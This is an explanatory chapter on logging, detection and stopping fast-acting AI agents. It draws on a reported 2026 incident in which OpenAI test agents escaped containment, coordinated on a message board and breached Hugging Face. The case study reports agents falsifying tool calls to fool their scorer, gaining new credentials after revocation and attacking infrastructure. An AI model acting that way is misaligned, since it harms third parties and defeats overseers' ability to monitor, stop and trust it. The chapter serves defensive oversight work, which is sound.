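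A company can combine the two approaches by having each system keep its own detailed log and send a short copy of each record to a central one, with identifiers and digests in place of personal data. The central log and the originals have different administrators, and an outside witness keeps the roots. An investigator can then search in one place, and a thief who breaks into the central log learns much less.

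A small shop may not be able to maintain this. Comparing the payment company's list with the refund server's log once a day takes little effort and would provide much of the benefit. A refund made with the old key on Ana's laptop should show up within about a day, whereas the accountant took two months to notice the refund for order 1143. But the comparison won't catch a refund that a planted instruction causes through the normal route, because that refund will appear in every log.

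## Logging and review when agents act at machine speed

Comparing logs daily may be enough to find one stray refund, but an agent that makes five calls a second can make 432,000 calls between comparisons. Such an agent acts at *machine speed*, too fast for a person to examine each action before the next one.

Software can write and store records about as fast as agents can act. Noticing trouble is harder, because a person or a program has to pick out a bad call from millions of ordinary ones. Stopping the agent is a separate task, and a company that notices trouble promptly can still stop the agent too late.

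### One day of records

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents around the clock, each making five calls a second, and each call produces a 2-kilobyte record. A person needs 10 seconds to read a record and works 8 hours a day. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real company:

```text
1,000 agents × 5 calls per second × 86,400 seconds = 432 million records
432 million records × 2 kilobytes                  = 864 gigabytes
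432 million records × 10 seconds of reading        = 4.32 billion seconds
4.32 billion seconds ÷ 28,800 seconds per workday  = 150,000 people
```

Writing the records is relatively easy. At the speed the AuditWeave library reached in its test, hashing and chaining the company's 5,000 records a second would use about 11% of one processor core, though saving the records usually takes longer.

Storage is also manageable. Keeping 180 days of records would take about 156 terabytes, or roughly $3,100 a month at an assumed $20 per terabyte. Full transcripts of what the agents read and generated would take far more space, but a company could still buy it. Human review is the harder limit, because a company could not hire the 150,000 readers it would need.

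### Recording before or after the action

A server can save a record before it acts, after it acts, or in batches.

| When the server saves the record | Delay for the agent | What a crash can lose | What happens if the log is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | One write, before every call | The result, but not the fact that the server was about to act | The server can refuse to act |
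| After the action | One write, before the agent gets its answer | All trace of an action that took place | The action has already happened |
| In batches, from memory | Almost none | Everything since the last batch | The server keeps acting until its memory fills up, then has to stop or discard records |

A server that handles 5,000 calls a second and saves its log records in one batch each second could lose 5,000 records in a crash. That may be acceptable for order lookups, but refunds are important enough to record both before and after the action. If each write takes 5 milliseconds and the payment company takes 800 to respond, the two writes add about 1% to the wait. The same writes would make a 20-millisecond lookup 50% longer, so it makes sense to batch the records for lookups and write those for refunds immediately.

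It is harder to decide what the server should do when the log is unavailable. If it refuses to act, a full disk can halt the whole business, and an attacker can cause that deliberately. If it carries on, an attacker can disable the log and then act unrecorded.

A local queue gives the company time to repair the log. At the example's rate of 10 megabytes of records a second, a 100-gigabyte disk could hold about 2 hours and 45 minutes of records. When the queue is nearly full, the server can keep answering lookups but refuse refunds.

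### Finding one bad call among millions

Reading a random sample is the simplest way to reduce the work. But a 1% sample of the day's records still contains 4.32 million records and would occupy 1,500 people. It also has only a 1% chance of including any particular bad call. If there are 45 bad calls, the chance of catching at least one is

```text
1 − 0.99^45 ≈ 36%
```

A 95% chance would require about 300 bad calls. Sampling is much better at measuring common errors. If 1% of the agents' calls use the wrong customer's record, one person could read 1,000 random log records in under three hours and expect to find about ten examples. The company would learn roughly how common the error is, but it wouldn't find most of the affected customers.

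The alternative is software that checks every record and raises an alarm. Suppose one call in a million is bad and the detector catches every one, but also raises an alarm for 0.1% of good calls:

```text
bad calls:    432 million × 0.0001% = 432
false alarms: 432 million × 0.1%    ≈ 432,000
```

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real, even though the detector catches every bad call and correctly clears 99.9% of good ones. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the company needs about 4,500 investigators.

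A second detector could check only the calls that the first one flagged. If it also caught every bad call and had a 0.1% false-alarm rate, about 432 false alarms would remain alongside the 432 real cases. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both might well flag an unusual but legitimate refund.

Exact rules are often better than a general search for suspicious behaviour. A rule that a refund must not exceed what the customer paid should cause very few false alarms, and the refund server can apply it before paying. The company can also raise one alarm for a group of related calls, so an investigator sees an agent's 300 failed logins as a single event. Neither method helps much with an attack that no rule covers.

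### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It ran them as agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

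The attack on Hugging Face was fast, but even on the busiest day the recovered actions were several seconds apart on average. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to its own summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peak at 7,677 on 11 July, an average of one recovered action every 11 seconds. At 10 seconds a record, one person could have read all 17,600 records in just over six working days.

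The list existed only because investigators had already separated those actions from the rest of the logs, and before that nobody knew which records to read. The attack was also hard to keep up with because the agents worked all weekend and shared what they learned. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

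Hugging Face first noticed the breach with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure doesn't give the time of the first useful alert. It reports that the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend response was too slow.

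OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. The times in this table come from its technical report, except that METR supplies the date on which Hugging Face locked the agents out:

| Date and time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a cyber test whose agents are using an internal package store as a message board. On-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop. |
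| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken administrator-level control of the package store. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from a Hugging Face production server. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity on its own systems. |
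| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face breach. |

OpenAI's decisive alert came more than eight days after the agents first obtained data from Hugging Face, and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. Agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and those attacks, rather than the activity at Hugging Face, triggered the alert.

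The earlier alerts show that detecting a problem isn't enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, the responders knew which test was responsible and what its agents were doing, but let it continue. On 5 July they acted firmly, yet OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. The people with authority to stop the tests needed the information other staff already had and a rule for what to do with it, rather than more records.

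### Two companies, two incomplete records

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could explain the attack from its own logs. Hugging Face had thousands of records of what the attacker did, but on 16 July it still didn't know which model was behind the agents. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but didn't know they recorded a break-in at another company. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

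Credentials linked the investigations at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials OpenAI had found during its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also seen the network name of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. Each company's evidence was much more informative when combined with the other's.

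METR then tried to reconstruct what the agents had done and why. OpenAI gave it a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate them from clock times that appeared in the transcripts, for example in a website's reply. In a test on about 139,000 known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The test favoured stretches with many known times, though, and METR warns that other estimates could be hours off.

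To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. It found the exact action for 93 and concluded that its transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' computing environments reset and erased recent history.

This test was valuable because METR's first collection had been much less complete. OpenAI had selected those transcripts, about 285 of them, by searching for signs of the intrusion. When OpenAI repeated METR's check on a larger sample, it estimated that the collection covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity, so an investigator who relied on the search results alone would have missed most of it.

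Some records were also false. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had made a tool call appear different from what happened. Tamper evidence wouldn't have exposed these records, because they were false when they were written. The ones METR found were small tests, apparently intended to fool the program that scored the agents rather than a human reviewer. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may be about different tests or logs, but neither report reconciles them.

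METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Activity had therefore dropped well before Hugging Face locked out the rest, and nobody can say how far the attack would have gone if those agents had continued. METR also couldn't rule out that agents altered the message board on 19 July, when they had administrator access to the system that stored it.

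The agents' motive is also in dispute. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the answers to their test, and OpenAI gives a similar explanation. METR examined the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. METR's explanation is probably better supported, because Hugging Face inferred the motive from actions alone. But METR relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and those models made mistakes.

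METR's independence had limits too. It took no payment, but it used OpenAI's data and free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

### Language models as log readers

A model can read far more than a person. If a 2-kilobyte record is about 500 tokens, the example company produces 216 billion tokens of records a day. By the end of its investigation, METR had permission to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read all those records once in nine hours. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reading them would cost $216,000 a day. Most companies would therefore use a cheaper filter first and give the model only the records that the filter flags.

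Both investigations of the breach depended on AI models. Hugging Face's agents analysed more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the timeline in hours, which the company says would usually take days. METR used about $400,000 worth of free model access in six days, roughly $300 per transcript, and believes it could not have done the investigation in that time without AI.

Neither case provides an accuracy rate, and Hugging Face didn't publish a comparison with human analysts. METR described serious errors by its model. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for deception missed the falsified tool calls, and even the later search designed to find them missed some. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these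 errors.

The model's reports were also hard to check. METR's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, often without highlighting the most important findings. The company in the example could have the same problem if it replaced 432 million records with a few thousand summaries that nobody had time to verify.

METR also noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's account didn't make the deception clear. Text in a log can mislead a model in other ways too, especially if an attacker wrote it. A model that reads logs should therefore not be able to issue refunds or change the log, and a person should check its important claims against the original records.

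METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for the review, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR didn't catch the model lying, but admits that it might not have noticed. Using a different model for at least part of the review would reduce the risk that the reviewing model shares the agents' blind spots.

Some models may refuse to analyze logs of an attack. Hugging Face first sent its logs to commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the logs because they contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers. This also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A company that expects to use a model in an emergency should test it on realistic logs beforehand.

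OpenAI now plans to use models to monitor agents while they work, not only afterwards. Its monitors read the agents' tool calls and their *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model generates before it acts. OpenAI writes that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR found no evidence that agents had falsified their reasoning to fool the scorer, which gives some support to this approach.

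The incident is no longer a fair test of OpenAI's claim, because the company improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying it. OpenAI's report also gives no false-alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every long-running agent would have caught these agents too, but people would have stopped paying attention to its alerts.

### How many calls happen before a stop

The number of calls an agent makes before it stops depends on its speed and on three delays:

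```text
calls before the stop = calls per second × (time to detect + time to decide + time to enforce)
```

Suppose the shop's monitoring takes 10 minutes to detect that an agent is issuing bad refunds, and an employee takes another 20 minutes to decide to stop it. If the agent then keeps working until its token expires an hour later, it runs for 90 minutes in total. At five calls a second, it makes 27,000 calls, 18,000 of them after the decision. The shop could prevent most of those 18,000 calls by making revocation take effect sooner.

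OpenAI's response on 19 July took 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first attempts to stop the tests. An agent making five calls a second could make about 100,000 calls in that time, though OpenAI doesn't publish the agents' actual call rate. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's own secret store 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert.

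**Online token checks.** The refund server can check each call's token with the authorization server. Once someone revokes the token, the next call fails. OAuth's standard method for this, token introspection, adds a network request to each call. In the example, the authorization server would have to handle 5,000 checks a second, and an outage there would stop every agent. If the refund server reuses each result for 30 seconds, it sends far fewer requests, but an agent whose token has been revoked can make at most 150 more calls.

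**Shared revocation signals.** The authorization server can instead notify other servers when it revokes access. The OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, has published a format for these messages called the Shared Signals Framework. The refund server then doesn't have to check every call with the authorization server, and it can receive notice of a revocation within seconds. But a server that hasn't subscribed receives no notice, and one that is offline may receive it late, so a short token lifetime is a sensible backup.

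**Rate limits.** If the refund server allows each agent one refund a minute, an agent that goes wrong for 5 hours and 34 minutes can issue 334 refunds instead of 100,000, even if nobody notices the problem. A limit per agent is less useful against a group, because 700 agents that each make one call a minute still make 42,000 an hour, so the server should also limit the total. Hugging Face's attackers averaged only one recovered action every 11 seconds at their peak, so a general speed limit might not have slowed them. Limits work best on particular actions, such as issuing refunds or reading secrets.

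**Approval for irreversible actions.** An agent can't be stopped in time if a single call does the damage, as with the PocketOS deletion. The server has to hold such a call until someone approves it, or make the action reversible for a while. People can keep up only if few calls need approval. If one call in 100,000 is irreversible, the example company has 4,320 to review a day, which takes nine people at a minute per call. If one in 1,000 is irreversible, the company needs 900 people, who would probably soon approve requests without reading them.

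Revoking a credential may not stop an agent that can get another one. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July and rebuilt the package store, but agents in the resumed tests found new ways to the internet within days. On 19 July, agents could create new administrator credentials for themselves, so OpenAI also had to stop the programs in which the agents were running, which took time. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving this family of models, but found another copy still in use on 29 July.

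SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that AI doesn't change the basic remedy, which is narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the accounts that software uses. These measures limit the damage, but security teams also have to respond faster, because 700 agents can work for two days if nobody responds over a weekend.

### Oversight, evidence or input for automatic checks

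There are three views of what logs are for when agents act this fast: to help humans oversee the agents, to provide evidence for later, or to supply input to software that can intervene. OpenAI's and METR's findings lend some support to each.

The best argument for human oversight is that serious trouble often builds slowly, even when individual calls are fast. Two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the breach of Hugging Face. In that time, a person needed only to recognise that agents were communicating in an unintended way and stop the test, which didn't require reading every call. But people did examine that alert and let the test continue. Automatic tools had also selected what they looked at, so this kind of oversight depends on software to choose what people review.

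Logs are useful as evidence because investigators can still learn a great deal from them months later. Without the transcripts, nobody outside OpenAI could have established how many agents took part or challenged the first explanation of their motive. Hugging Face used its records to find out which credentials it had to replace. METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A log can serve this purpose however fast the agents act, as long as someone keeps it. But it can't return a customer's data or undo a payment, so a company that relies on evidence alone accepts every loss that happens before the investigation.

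Supporters of automatic checks can reply that only software can act before an agent's next call. OpenAI already recommends that customers of Codex, its coding tool, have a second model review calls that need special permissions. That model can block a call or ask the user. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested from the Hugging Face incident.

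False alarms are the main difficulty. With 432,000 of them a day, stopping an agent after every alarm would interrupt each of the company's 1,000 agents about once every 200 seconds. The response should therefore depend on how reliable the check is and how much harm the call could do. If a refund breaks an exact rule, the system can block it outright, but if a model only flags it as suspicious, the system might just delay the call or send it to a person. Companies will disagree about when to block, delay or review a call, because wrongly blocking or allowing one would do very different amounts of harm at a hospital and at a company testing a new website.

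For logs to support oversight, someone also has to decide in advance what to do when staff can't tell whether an alarm is false. Under a revised rule, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface something concerning. If the staff who are paged can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answers the page.

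Even if OpenAI meets both targets, an agent making five calls a second could make 18,000 calls in the hour between the warning and the decision. The new rule will also interrupt some harmless experiments. But on 27 June, responders had correctly traced a genuine alert to a test, and the rule would have required them to pause that test.
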